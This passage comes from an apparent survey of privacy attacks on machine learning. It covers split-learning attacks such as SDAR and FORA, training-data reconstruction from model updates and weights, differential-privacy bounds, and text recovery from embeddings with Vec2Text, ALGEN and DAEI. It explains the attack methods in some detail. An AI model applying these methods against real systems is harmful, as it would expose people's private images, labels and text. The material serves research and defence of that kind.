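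At level 7 on ResNet-20, SDAR's reconstructions looked only slightly worse than FSHA's, although FSHA controls what the client model learns and SDAR does not. The client's classifier trained normally under SDAR. The attack adds little work for the server. At level 7, a round of training with SDAR took 0.174 seconds on half of an A100 processor, so the full 20,000 rounds took just under an hour.

Removing SDAR's components one at a time shows which of them matter:

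| Version of SDAR, ResNet-20 at level 7 | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0212 |
| Without labels as input | 0.0229 |
| Without the discriminator on images | 0.0234 |
| Without the discriminator on features | 0.0579 |
| Without either discriminator | 0.0607 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the discriminator on features. Without it, SDAR did no better than PCAT, even though the other discriminator was still pushing the reconstructions to look natural. This supports the view that the plain attack fails because shadow and client features don't match, rather than because the inversion network is weak.

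SDAR and FORA agree on this point, but we can't rank the two attacks from these papers because neither paper tests the other's attack and they use different client models. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence, singles out SDAR as the notable example of what a passive server can recover.

### Depth and width

Keeping more layers on the client made every attack that trains a shadow less accurate, but it did not stop SDAR. Zhu and colleagues also ran SDAR at levels 8 and 9 of ResNet-20. At level 9, the client holds every convolutional layer and the server holds only a final classifier of 650 weights. The reconstruction error was still falling when training ended.

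The result at level 9 is surprising because the server's part first averages each of 64 feature maps over the whole image. The classification loss depends only on those averages, so it is the same wherever a feature appears in the image. The discriminator must therefore have supplied most of the information about layout, which fits the finding that SDAR depends on the discriminator.

The extra layers also do not reduce the amount of data the server receives. At each level from 7 to 9, ResNet-20 represents a CIFAR-10 image as an 8 × 8 grid with 64 features at each position. This comes to 4,096 numbers, a third more than the image has pixel values.

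Width changes this amount. Zhu and colleagues halved and doubled the number of filters in each layer, giving 2,048 or 8,192 numbers at level 7, and SDAR's reconstructions generally improved with width. The exception was ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where wider layers helped less clearly, perhaps because the standard width already preserved enough detail. Zhu and colleagues point out that wider networks had often seemed safer because they are more complex, and argue that earlier attacks looked stronger than they were because their targets were unusually wide. PCAT's VGG16, for instance, sends 8,192 numbers per CIFAR-10 image at the second split point.

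However, the number of values sent is only a rough guide. The deepest CIFAR-10 split in the FORA experiments also sends 4,096 values, arranged as 256 features on a 4 × 4 grid, and FORA recovered almost nothing from them. A coarser grid preserves less information about where things are, though the client model and the attack were also different. Cihangiroglu and colleagues cite a mathematical result that gives a reason not to rely on small features alone. If the possible inputs all lie close to what some generative model can produce, an attacker may need far fewer measurements than the input has dimensions.

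### Auxiliary data and an unfamiliar architecture

SDAR needs fewer images than the server gets when the data is split equally between server and client. The table shows SDAR's error at level 7 as the server's set shrinks relative to the client's.

| Server's images as a share of the client's | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.0212 | 0.0225 | 0.0232 | 0.0248 | 0.0297 |
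| CIFAR-10, PlainNet-20 | 0.0350 | 0.0353 | 0.0365 | 0.0363 | 0.0435 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PlainNet-20 | 0.0419 | 0.0458 | 0.0557 | 0.0605 | 0.0650 |

With 5% of the data, SDAR's error on ResNet-20 was still about half of PCAT's with all of it. On Tiny ImageNet with PlainNet-20, however, SDAR's error with 5% of the data was higher than the 0.0610 that PCAT reached with the full set. The discriminators have to learn what is typical of 200 classes from few images of each.

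Missing classes had a similar effect. Removing five of CIFAR-100's classes from the server's images barely changed the error on ResNet-20, from 0.0220 to 0.0231, and removing ten raised it to 0.0329. The server cannot use images from classes that the client does not have, because its layers have no output for them. PCAT has the same restriction, but FORA ignores labels, so its server can use any images from the right domain. Zhu and colleagues had left open whether a passive attack could work with unlabelled images, and FORA's results show that it can, at least at shallower splits.

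When the server did not know the client's architecture, SDAR's error at level 7 on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0212 to 0.0258. This was a mild test, because the shadow was the client's own network without its shortcut connections and still had the same number and size of layers. FORA's experiments are better evidence that a passive attacker does not need to know the architecture, since its plain convolutional shadow had little in common with MobileNet. A shadow that is too simple can fail, as Gao and Zhang found on MNIST, where a smaller pseudo-client reached only 73.6% accuracy, while a matching one and a larger one each reached about 97%. An attacker who is unsure should therefore err toward a larger shadow.

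The attack is somewhat harder when several clients hold different kinds of data. Zhu and colleagues divided Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes among the clients, who took turns training. SDAR's error at level 7 rose from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0383 with two and 0.0419 with ten. The server knows which client each batch comes from and can choose its own images to match.

### Recovering labels that the client keeps

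In U-shaped split learning, the server cannot compute the classification loss for its shadow, because the client also holds the last layers. PCAT and SDAR both add a second shadow, $\tilde h$, for those layers. The server trains the two shadows together on its own labelled images, so that $\tilde h(s(\tilde f(a)))$ gives the label of $a$. It can then guess the private labels by computing $\tilde h(s(z))$ for the features $z$ that the client sends.

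Gao and Zhang report that PCAT recovered 96.6% of MNIST labels with five images per digit when the client kept the last two layers. CIFAR-10 labels were harder to recover with very little data. PCAT recovered 19.3% of them with ten images per class and 89.1% with 25.

On Zhu and colleagues' networks, PCAT's accuracy fell to 15.5% for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 at level 7, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. SDAR's accuracy was above 98% at every level from 4 to 7. Its reconstruction error at level 7 was 0.0247, close to the 0.0212 for ordinary split learning. Unlike the shadow models, the server's own layers trained on the private images, and Zhu and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that those layers had memorised information about the client's data.

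Labels were harder to recover when there were more classes. With ResNet-20, SDAR correctly recovered about 74% of the labels on CIFAR-100 and between 37% and 42% on Tiny ImageNet. Random guessing would get 1% and 0.5% right, so the attack still exposed many labels. The client in these tests kept only an averaging step and one layer of weights, and the results may not hold for clients that keep more of the model.

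SDAR needs an extra step to achieve this. In each round, the server randomizes the labels of some of its own images, with a probability of 10% to 40% depending on the dataset and network. Without this step, label accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply, in the worst case almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but an overfitted classifier would normally do no worse than chance. Accuracy near zero suggests that the shadows consistently matched features to the wrong classes.

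This mistake can occur in the two-number example. If $\tilde f$ reverses the signs of both numbers and $\tilde h$ reverses the labels, the classification loss is as low as possible and the discriminator does not detect the error, but the server gets every private label wrong. In ordinary split learning, the server's own final layers prevent this because their outputs have fixed meanings.

The U-shaped attack also took more tuning. Zhu and colleagues tried several settings for each dataset and network, kept the best, and restarted the few runs that failed to converge. They argue that a server could do the same by running the attack repeatedly on saved features and collecting all the reconstructions. But the server would have to choose among them without the originals, so its results could be worse than the published ones.

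Label recovery is a more serious threat when the network is a language model. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* points out that the labels are the client's own text shifted by one position, so a server that recovers the labels has recovered the text.

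## Recovering training records from model updates and weights

Attackers on split learning use a shadow model to stand in for a client model they cannot query. Shadow models can also supply training examples for an attack on a trained model. A training record affects the model's weights, and therefore its predictions, but an attacker starts with no examples that pair these effects with the record that caused them. The attacker can create such pairs by training many shadow models on its own records, then use the pairs to train a network that reconstructs a record from its effects.

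The attacker is now inverting a whole training procedure instead of one network's output, so producing each pair takes a training run rather than the single query the earlier attacks needed.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, attacked classifiers whose owners keep training them on newly collected data. Their attacker can query the classifier before and after an update but never sees its weights. It knows the architecture and has data from the same distribution as the training data. The attack runs as follows:

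1. The attacker queries the old and new versions with the same 100 records of its own, the probing set. It joins each version's prediction vectors into one long vector and takes the difference, $\delta = y_{\text{old}} - y_{\text{new}}$. With ten classes, $\delta$ has 1,000 entries.
2. It trains a shadow model on its own data and makes 10,000 updated copies, each by continuing the training on different new records.
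3. It probes the shadow model and every copy in the same way, which gives 10,000 pairs of a difference and the records that caused it.
4. It trains a network on these pairs. An encoder compresses $\delta$ to 64 numbers, and a decoder turns them into an estimate of the new data. The attacker then feeds in the real $\delta$.

In the simplest case, the model is updated with one record. The attack inferred the record's label correctly in 96% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 68% on MNIST, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. On Insta-NY it reached 97%, compared with 29% for guessing. Each record in that dataset contains the number of Instagram check-ins at one New York location for every hour of the week, and the label is the type of location.

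To reconstruct the record itself, Salem and colleagues took the decoder from an autoencoder trained on the attacker's data and trained it further on the pairs. They used a random record of the same class as a baseline. Its squared error was 1.22 times the attack's on MNIST, 2.07 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times on Insta-NY.

These gains are smaller than they look, because guessing a random record from the right class gives, on average, twice the squared error of guessing the class average. An attacker who inferred the label and guessed that class's average would have done almost as well on CIFAR-10 and Insta-NY, and better on MNIST. The MNIST reconstructions did resemble the originals in slant and shape, so the attack recovered some information beyond the label, but the evidence that it recovered such detail is much weaker than the evidence that it recovered labels.

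When an update contains 100 records, $\delta$ mixes their traces, and the network has to return a set of records in no particular order. Salem and colleagues used a generator that receives the encoded $\delta$ together with random noise, so that each draw of noise gives a different candidate $\hat x$. For an updating set $U$, its reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{x \in U} \min_{\hat{x}} \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 .$$

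Only the candidate nearest to each real record counts, so the generator can map any noise input to any record. A discriminator helps make the candidates realistic. The attacker generates 20,000 candidates, groups them into 100 clusters, and keeps the one nearest the centre of each cluster.

Salem and colleagues scored the attack by pairing reconstructions with originals one to one, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error. The mean squared error was 0.051 on MNIST, 0.036 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on Insta-NY. A baseline that clustered the attacker's own data into 100 groups, with no access to the model, had errors 20% to 25% higher. That is a real gain, but a generator can get a lower squared error than real images just by producing smoother ones. A stricter test would run the same generator on the $\delta$ of an unrelated update.

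The attack's performance fell by less than 2% when the shadow model had a different architecture. Changing the data had a larger effect. When check-ins from Los Angeles were used in place of those from New York, label accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, and the error for a single record rose from 0.68 to 1.1, compared with about 0.73 for the class average.

Salem and colleagues call their setting simplified because the owner trains only on new data and adds at most 100 records at a time. The attacker also needs both versions of the model. This requirement may be realistic, since companies hosting models often keep old versions for rollback, auditing or debugging, according to *TRACE* (2026). *TRACE* describes an attack on language models whose owners have removed some training text. The attacker compares the versions before and after the removal to search for the missing text, so trying to delete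 a record can help expose it.

In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, *Updates-Leak* produced more realistic images than an attack that works from gradients without auxiliary data. None of the ten attacks they tested reconstructed its target data exactly.

### An attacker who lacks only one record

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gives the attacker far more information. This informed adversary knows the released model's weights, the training algorithm with all its settings, and every training record except one. It may also have side knowledge about the missing record, such as other images of the same kind.

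Balle and colleagues admit that such an attacker is unrealistic, but give two reasons for assuming one. A model that resists this attacker also resists weaker ones, and the definition of differential privacy, a mathematical privacy guarantee, implicitly assumes an attacker who knows all the other records.

For some simple models, this attacker needs no trained network. If the training loss is convex and the developer has minimised it exactly, the gradients of all the records add up to zero at the final weights $\theta$. The attacker can compute the gradients of the known records $D_-$, so it also knows the gradient of the missing record $z$:

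$$\nabla_\theta\, c(z, \theta) = -\sum_{z' \in D_-} \nabla_\theta\, c(z', \theta),$$

where $c$ is the loss for one record.

Suppose a developer fits a straight line by least squares to the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and a secret third point, and releases the line $y = 0.5 + 0.5x$. The line is too high by 0.5 at the first point and too low by 1 at the second. For a least-squares line, these errors must sum to zero, so the line is 0.5 too high at the secret point. The errors, each multiplied by its point's $x$, must also sum to zero. The two known points contribute −1 to this sum, so $0.5x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The line's value there is 1.5, so the secret point is (2, 1).

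Balle and colleagues derive a similar formula for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. The formula recovers the record exactly, whether or not the model has overfitted. With two unknown records, there would be more unknowns than equations.

### A network that takes weights as input

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a reconstructor network. The attacker adds one record of its own, $\bar z_i$, to the known records and trains a shadow model with weights $\bar\theta_i$ on the combined set. After repeating this for thousands of records, the attacker trains the reconstructor to return $\bar z_i$ from $\bar\theta_i$, then applies it to the released weights.

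The target classifiers were small, with about 8,000 weights for MNIST and 55,000 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifier was trained on 10,000 known images and the CIFAR-10 classifier on 5,000, plus the secret image in each case. Balle and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier's initial weights, and the attacker trained every shadow model from them. They also used all the data in every training step, which removed nearly all randomness from training. They tested each reconstructor on 1,000 released models, each with a different secret image.

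They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was closer to the secret image than the most similar image the attacker already had, since the attacker must then have learned something particular about the secret image from the model. The average distance to that most similar image, in mean squared error, was 0.0232 for MNIST and 0.0291 for CIFAR-10. The attack reached 0.0089 and 0.0049. Beating these baselines took about 8,000 shadow models on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, although some digits were already reconstructed well with 1,000.

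| Setting | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for success | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the model's logits | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attacker uses only some of the layers | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| Target model uses ReLU activations | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker does not know the initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attacker could query the model with 200 or 500 images and give the reconstructor the resulting logits instead of the weights (third row). Shadow models built with CIFAR-100 images worked about as well on CIFAR-10 targets, so the attacker's side knowledge did not have to match the target's dataset.

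ReLU, a very common activation function, sets negative values to zero, and its gradient for those values is also zero. Balle and colleagues found that the secret image's gradient was zero for more than 60% of the weights throughout training, which probably explains why the image left a weaker trace.

The attack failed when the attacker did not know the initial weights. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions had a higher error than a uniform grey image. Balle and colleagues tried again on MNIST with 5 million shadow models, using 500 different sets of initial weights for each of 10,000 images, but the result did not improve. They also trained 1,000 models with and without a given image. When all the models shared the same initial weights, their losses on that image perfectly separated the models trained on it from the rest. With random initial weights, the two sets of losses overlapped almost completely.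 Variation in the initial weights seems to hide the effect of a single record.

An attacker could know the initial weights if the developer's public code fixes the random seed, or if the developer started from a published model. Knowing the weights from late in training helps less. Reconstructions were worse when the known weights came from an MNIST classifier that was already more than 92% accurate, probably because such a model changes little in response to one more image.

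The CIFAR-10 classifiers were also poor, with about 40% accuracy. Training one for 500 passes through the data instead of 100 raised its accuracy from 38.8% to 45.1%, and the attack's error rose from 0.0049 to 0.0761. When the training algorithm was Adam, the attack still worked after 500 passes, with an error of 0.0143. The standard classifier had barely overfitted, and an ordinary test for whether an image was in its training set did little better than chance. A developer who runs only that test could therefore miss that an informed adversary can recover training images.

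### Why weak differential privacy can be enough

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the outcome of training. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in E].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and usually more noise.

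Balle and colleagues turned this into a limit on reconstruction. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the best guess made without the model falls within a distance $\eta$ of the secret record. Then no attack, even by an informed adversary, can get that close with a probability above

$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

This is because, if the developer swapped the secret record for an unrelated one before training, the model would contain nothing about the secret, and the attack would succeed with probability at most $\kappa$. Training on the real record instead can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$.

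If a record has many dimensions and the attacker knows little about it, $\kappa$ is tiny. Suppose the attacker knows only that the record lies in a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. A guess lands within $\eta$ of the record with probability at most $\eta^d$. For $d = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and $\eta = 0.5$, this bound is $2^{-784}$. Even $\varepsilon = 100$ multiplies the bound by only about $2^{144}$, so the attack still has practically no chance. In general, reconstruction stays infeasible as long as $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $d$.

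Hiding membership requires a much smaller $\varepsilon$. An attacker who has to decide which of two equally likely records was in the training set starts with a 50% chance of being right. The definition allows that chance to rise to $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.3% for $\varepsilon = 5$. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the definition offers no meaningful protection.

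The experiments agreed with the theory. Large values of $\varepsilon$ stopped the reconstructor on MNIST with negligible loss of accuracy. Under strong privacy, the reconstructor produced realistic digits that were completely wrong.

Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, however, and an attacker usually knows a good deal about them. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, studied how much this matters. They measure privacy with a related parameter, $\rho$, where a value of about 1 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 8$ under common settings. If the secret record is normally distributed with equal, independent variation in all $d$ dimensions, their bound on the error of any attack, relative to always guessing the mean, becomes

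$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2} \ge e^{-2\rho/d}.$$

With $\rho = d/10$, at least 82% of the attacker's initial error must remain. With $\rho = 3d$, the bound falls to 0.25%. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also built an attack on private linear regression that succeeds when $\rho$ is much larger than $d$, so the bound is close to tight for that model. But if the records vary in only $s$ directions and the attacker knows which, reconstruction becomes a risk at $\rho \approx s$. A developer who sets $\rho$ based on the number of pixels may therefore allow far too much leakage.

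Balle and colleagues' bound can also be too pessimistic. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) argues that $\kappa$ depends on the record that is easiest to guess, which may be far easier than the one a real attacker is after. Bourne and Allison raise a different problem, which is that a guarantee against coming within a set distance of a record suits secrets that are harmful only when recovered almost exactly, but a partial reconstruction of an image can also do harm.

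Levi (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proves that a sufficiently accurate membership test can be turned into a reconstruction attack under certain conditions. The attacker designs a difficult family of data distributions and knows which distribution produced the data. The test must also have a very low false-positive rate, which shrinks with the square of the number of training records. The result applies to an attacker with enough prior knowledge and does not show that the attack would work on an ordinary image classifier.

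### Small training sets and a less informed attacker

*Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) removed the least realistic assumptions by considering an attacker who knows none of the training records or random seeds. The attacker does know the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm, the number of training records, and the distribution they came from.

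The targets were transfer-learned classifiers. To build one, a developer takes a network already trained on a large public dataset, replaces its last layer or layers, and trains only the new part on a small private dataset. Maciazek and Allison used private sets of 10 to 40 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. In the CelebA test, the classifier learns to recognise one person. A training set of 40 contains four photographs of that person and 36 of other people, and the attacker tries to recover one of the four.

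For each experiment, they trained 2.56 million shadow models on different small sets. This was feasible because the public layers never change, which let them compute each image's features once and then train only a few thousand weights per model. The reconstructor trained on the resulting weights for up to 72 hours on one consumer graphics card.

This attack worked without knowledge of the random seed, whereas the attack of Balle and colleagues failed without the initial weights. One likely reason is that the new part of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers is a single layer with a convex training loss, so training from different starting points leads to similar weights. The initial weights were also very small. Larger random initial weights weakened the attack, but making them large enough to stop it completely badly reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

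Maciazek and Allison count a reconstruction as a hit if it is close enough to any candidate training image, so the test becomes easier as the training set grows. Suppose an attacker ignores the model and always submits the same typical image, which is close enough to 5% of all images. That attacker scores a hit on 40% of training sets of 10 images and on 87% of sets of 40.

They therefore report a true-positive rate, which is the share of hits when the reconstructor receives the weights of the model trained on those images. They also report a false-positive rate, which is the share on the same images when it receives unrelated weights. In the CelebA test with 40 images, the true-positive rate was 34.1% and the false-positive rate was 10.2%, so almost a third as many hits would have occurred by coincidence.

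Requiring closer matches lowers both rates. The table gives the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 1%.

| Private dataset | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The attack clearly recovers individual images when there is one image per class, or one photograph of the person. The reconstructor tends to return a generic member of the class when there are four, and few of its matches are close enough to the originals to rule out coincidence. An attacker also cannot tell which reconstructions match without having the originals.

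Differential privacy reduces accuracy much more here than in the experiments of Balle and colleagues, because with only a few training records, each one has a large influence on the model, and hiding that influence takes a lot of noise. Maciazek and Allison looked for the weakest privacy setting that kept the true-positive rate at or below 1.5% when the false-positive rate was 1%. That setting lowered the accuracy of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers by more than 30 percentage points with 10 training images, and by slightly more than 10 points with 40.

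### How far the costs limit the attacks

A reconstructor that takes every weight as a separate input quickly becomes too large as the model grows. Balle and colleagues' reconstructor for a CIFAR-10 classifier had 226 million weights, about 4,000 for each input weight. At that ratio, a reconstructor for ResNet-50's roughly 25 million weights would need around 100 billion, and the attacker would also have to train thousands of ResNet-50s as shadow models. Using only a few layers, or only the model's outputs, as input makes the reconstructor smaller but does not reduce the number of shadow models. Balle and colleagues present their attack as a way for developers to test a model before release, and do not expect real attackers to use it. Wen and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because few attackers would know the rest of the dataset.

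Another kind of attack on weights uses no shadow models and instead searches for a training set that satisfies equations that certain networks approximately obey after long training. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that, if the real data do not span the whole input space, infinitely many other training sets satisfy the same equations, some arbitrarily far from the real one. In its experiments, the search was less accurate when the attacker knew less about the data. Shadow models take a lot of computation to train, but the records used to train them give the attacker knowledge about the data.

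Transfer learning removes most of the computation, because the attacker has to imitate only the last layers and can train millions of shadow models. The attack is therefore most practical against a published classifier that someone has adapted to a few private images, or to a dataset in which one class has very few examples. The attacker must still know how the developer trained the new layers and have similar data. When Maciazek and Allison trained the reconstructor on CIFAR-100 images and attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on 10 images, the true-positive rate was 17.1% at a false-positive rate of 4.4%.

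## Recovering text from embeddings, output probabilities and hidden states

When the private input is text, the inversion network is usually a language model that writes its estimate one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in the language model Llama-2 and about 128,000 in Llama-3. Given an observation $z$, the attacker trains the network $G$ to give a high probability to each token of the original text $x$:

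$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_G(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z).$$

Words can't be averaged as pixels can, so where an image decoder would return a blur, a text decoder writes something plausible, and its mistakes are hard to spot. For example, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, inverted a prompt that asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The reconstruction had the same structure but asked about *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

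The strictest measure of success is the share of texts that the attacker recovers exactly. Token F1 gives credit for partial recovery by combining the share of reconstructed tokens that occur in the original with the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction. It ignores their order. In another example from Morris and colleagues, the original was a question about the rules of "a sit-and-go poker tournament", and the reconstruction was a question about the rules of "a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament". Counting whole words, the original has 9, the reconstruction has 11, and they share 8, so F1 is 2 × 8/(9 + 11), or 80%. BLEU also rewards correct order, because it compares runs of up to four tokens. All three scores are given as percentages below.

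Text takes up far less space than the vectors computed from it. Choosing one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens contains at most 480 bits. A vector of 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits. With text, unlike with pixels, the attacker can also recover the input perfectly from a slightly inaccurate estimate, as long as the nearest valid token is still the right one at every position.

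### Guessing a text and correcting the guess

An embedding model turns a text into one fixed-length vector and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Search systems, and chatbots that look up documents, store these embeddings in large databases. The generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), from 2023, takes the most direct approach to recovering text from them. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), the attacker queries the embedding model with their own texts and trains a language model to write each text from its embedding.

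Vec2Text, from the same year, adds a way to check and improve the guess. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe two networks, both built from the small language model T5:

1. The inverter converts the target embedding $z$ into 16 vectors, which T5 reads as if they were tokens, and writes a first guess $\hat x_0$.
2. The attacker submits the guess to the embedding model $f$ and gets back $f(\hat x_0)$.
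3. The corrector receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a new guess:

$$\hat x_{k+1} = C\big(z,\; f(\hat x_k),\; z - f(\hat x_k),\; \hat x_k\big).$$

4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the target.

The attacker runs the trained inverter on its own texts, then trains the corrector to fix the resulting guesses.

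Vec2Text combines a trained inverse with a search. At every step, it embeds its guess and compares the result with the observed embedding. The attacker must therefore be able to query the embedding model during the attack, not only before training. In its strongest setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

### Commercial embedding models

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes reported a test of Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on the older open model GTR-base. For each embedding model, they trained both of Vec2Text's networks on 8.8 million short web passages. The test set had 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

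| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Elaasar and Lopes took the health-related texts from a public collection of chatbot prompts, not from patient records, by searching for words such as "doctor" and "symptom". Many such prompts follow a common pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which may be why they are the easiest to recover. This explanation is consistent with the results for the paraphrases, which ask for the same things as the general instructions in less common wording. Vec2Text recovered fewer paraphrases than general instructions from every embedding model.

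Elaasar and Lopes did not test the attack without the right embedding. This matters little for exact matches, since hardly anyone could guess a whole 60-character text by chance. It matters more for their looser measure of similarity, on which every kind of prose scored above 87 out of 100, because a fluent text on the right subject can score well and still have the wrong names and numbers.

GTR-base's results are far below the 92% from 2023, but the two tests differ. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one candidate at each step, so an attacker who allowed more of both would probably recover more. Their test texts also came from different sources than the training passages. They trained each network only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The larger vectors of text-embedding-3-small (1,536 numbers, against 768 for GTR-base) may have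 helped, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

Training the two networks for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

### Translating between two embedding spaces

An attacker who wants to avoid training a new decoder for every embedding model can translate the victim's embeddings into a space that it can already decode. ALGEN, a 2025 attack that Raelijohn and colleagues summarise, does this with a linear map. The attacker trains a text generator on embeddings from its own model, using as much public text as it likes. It then needs a small number of texts for which it has both its own embedding $u_i$ and the victim's embedding $v_i$, and it can get these by querying the victim's model. A least-squares fit gives the map:

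$$W = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \lVert W v_i - u_i \rVert^2 .$$

To read a stolen embedding $v$, the attacker feeds $Wv$ to its generator.

Suppose both models used only two dimensions, and the victim's space were a rotated copy of the attacker's. Two texts whose embeddings point in different directions would be enough to find the rotation, and the attacker could then map every other embedding between the two spaces. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a few pairs determine $W$ only in the directions those pairs cover. The attack therefore works best when most of the variation between texts lies in a few directions and the two models arrange texts in roughly the same way.

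TEIA, from 2024, is for attackers who cannot query the victim's model. They train a shadow model on a small leaked set of texts and their embeddings, and attack that instead. Raelijohn and colleagues report its scores on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On questions embedded by an OpenAI model, TEIA scored 22.3% and GEIA scored 14.3%. On news articles, they scored 12.7% and 6.1%. These scores are low, so an attacker in this setting may recover only the subject and a few words.

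Vec2Text and ALGEN both require the attacker to know which embedding model to query. Raelijohn and colleagues show that a search system can reveal which model it uses even if it returns only an unordered set of documents. The attacker sends the system unusual queries, such as random strings of letters, and runs the same queries through each candidate model on a copy of the documents. Different models retrieve different documents for such queries, so the attacker can rule out candidates until one is left.

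### Embeddings with added noise

Adding a little random noise to each embedding before release ruins ordinary Vec2Text while barely affecting search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) explains why Vec2Text fails and presents an attack that copes with the noise. With 768 dimensions and noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$ on each, the noise vector has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{768}$, or 0.28. Vec2Text's corrector compares the target embedding with the embedding of a guess, to which the system also adds fresh noise, so the difference between them contains noise of typical length 0.39. As the guess improves, the useful part of the difference shrinks but the noise does not, and the corrector ends up basing its changes on noise.

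Their attack, DAEI, removes some of the noise first. Normally one would train a denoiser $h$ on pairs of noisy and clean embeddings, but Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has only noisy ones. For normally distributed noise, a formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the denoiser's average error without the clean embedding $z$. If $y$ is the noisy embedding and $d$ the number of dimensions,

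$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h(y) - z \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i}\Big] - d\sigma^2 .$$

The first term penalises the denoiser for changing its input too much, and the derivatives penalise it for letting small fluctuations in the input affect its output. For example, suppose a single number $z$ has variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the denoiser returns $cy$. Then $y$ has variance 2, and the right-hand side is $2(c-1)^2 + 2c - 1$. Its minimum is 0.5, at $c = 0.5$. This gives the same best guess and error as the earlier calculation for the noisy feature $x_1 + n$, which used the true distribution of $x_1$.

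The attacker trains the denoiser this way, trains an inverter on denoised embeddings, and then trains both together so that the denoiser preserves the information the inverter uses. Finally, the attacker trains a corrector that compares only denoised embeddings. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on GTR-base and on GTE-base, which has a different architecture, with texts cut to 32 tokens. The table lists BLEU, then token F1.

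| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 62.5 / 86.6 | 43.9 / 76.2 |
| Vec2Text trained without noise, tested with noise | 13.5 / 50.1 | 8.5 / 32.2 |
| Vec2Text trained and tested with noise | 19.2 / 58.1 | 12.5 / 39.6 |
| Denoiser and inverter trained separately | 36.2 / 72.1 | 26.9 / 58.5 |
| DAEI | 48.8 / 77.2 | 31.5 / 63.4 |

Denoising, like the predicted saliency maps in Zhao and colleagues' attack on classifiers, adds no information about the private input, so the improvement over Vec2Text trained with noise must come from easier training and better corrections. It came even though the denoiser removed only 29% of the squared error on GTR-base and 24% on GTE-base before joint training.

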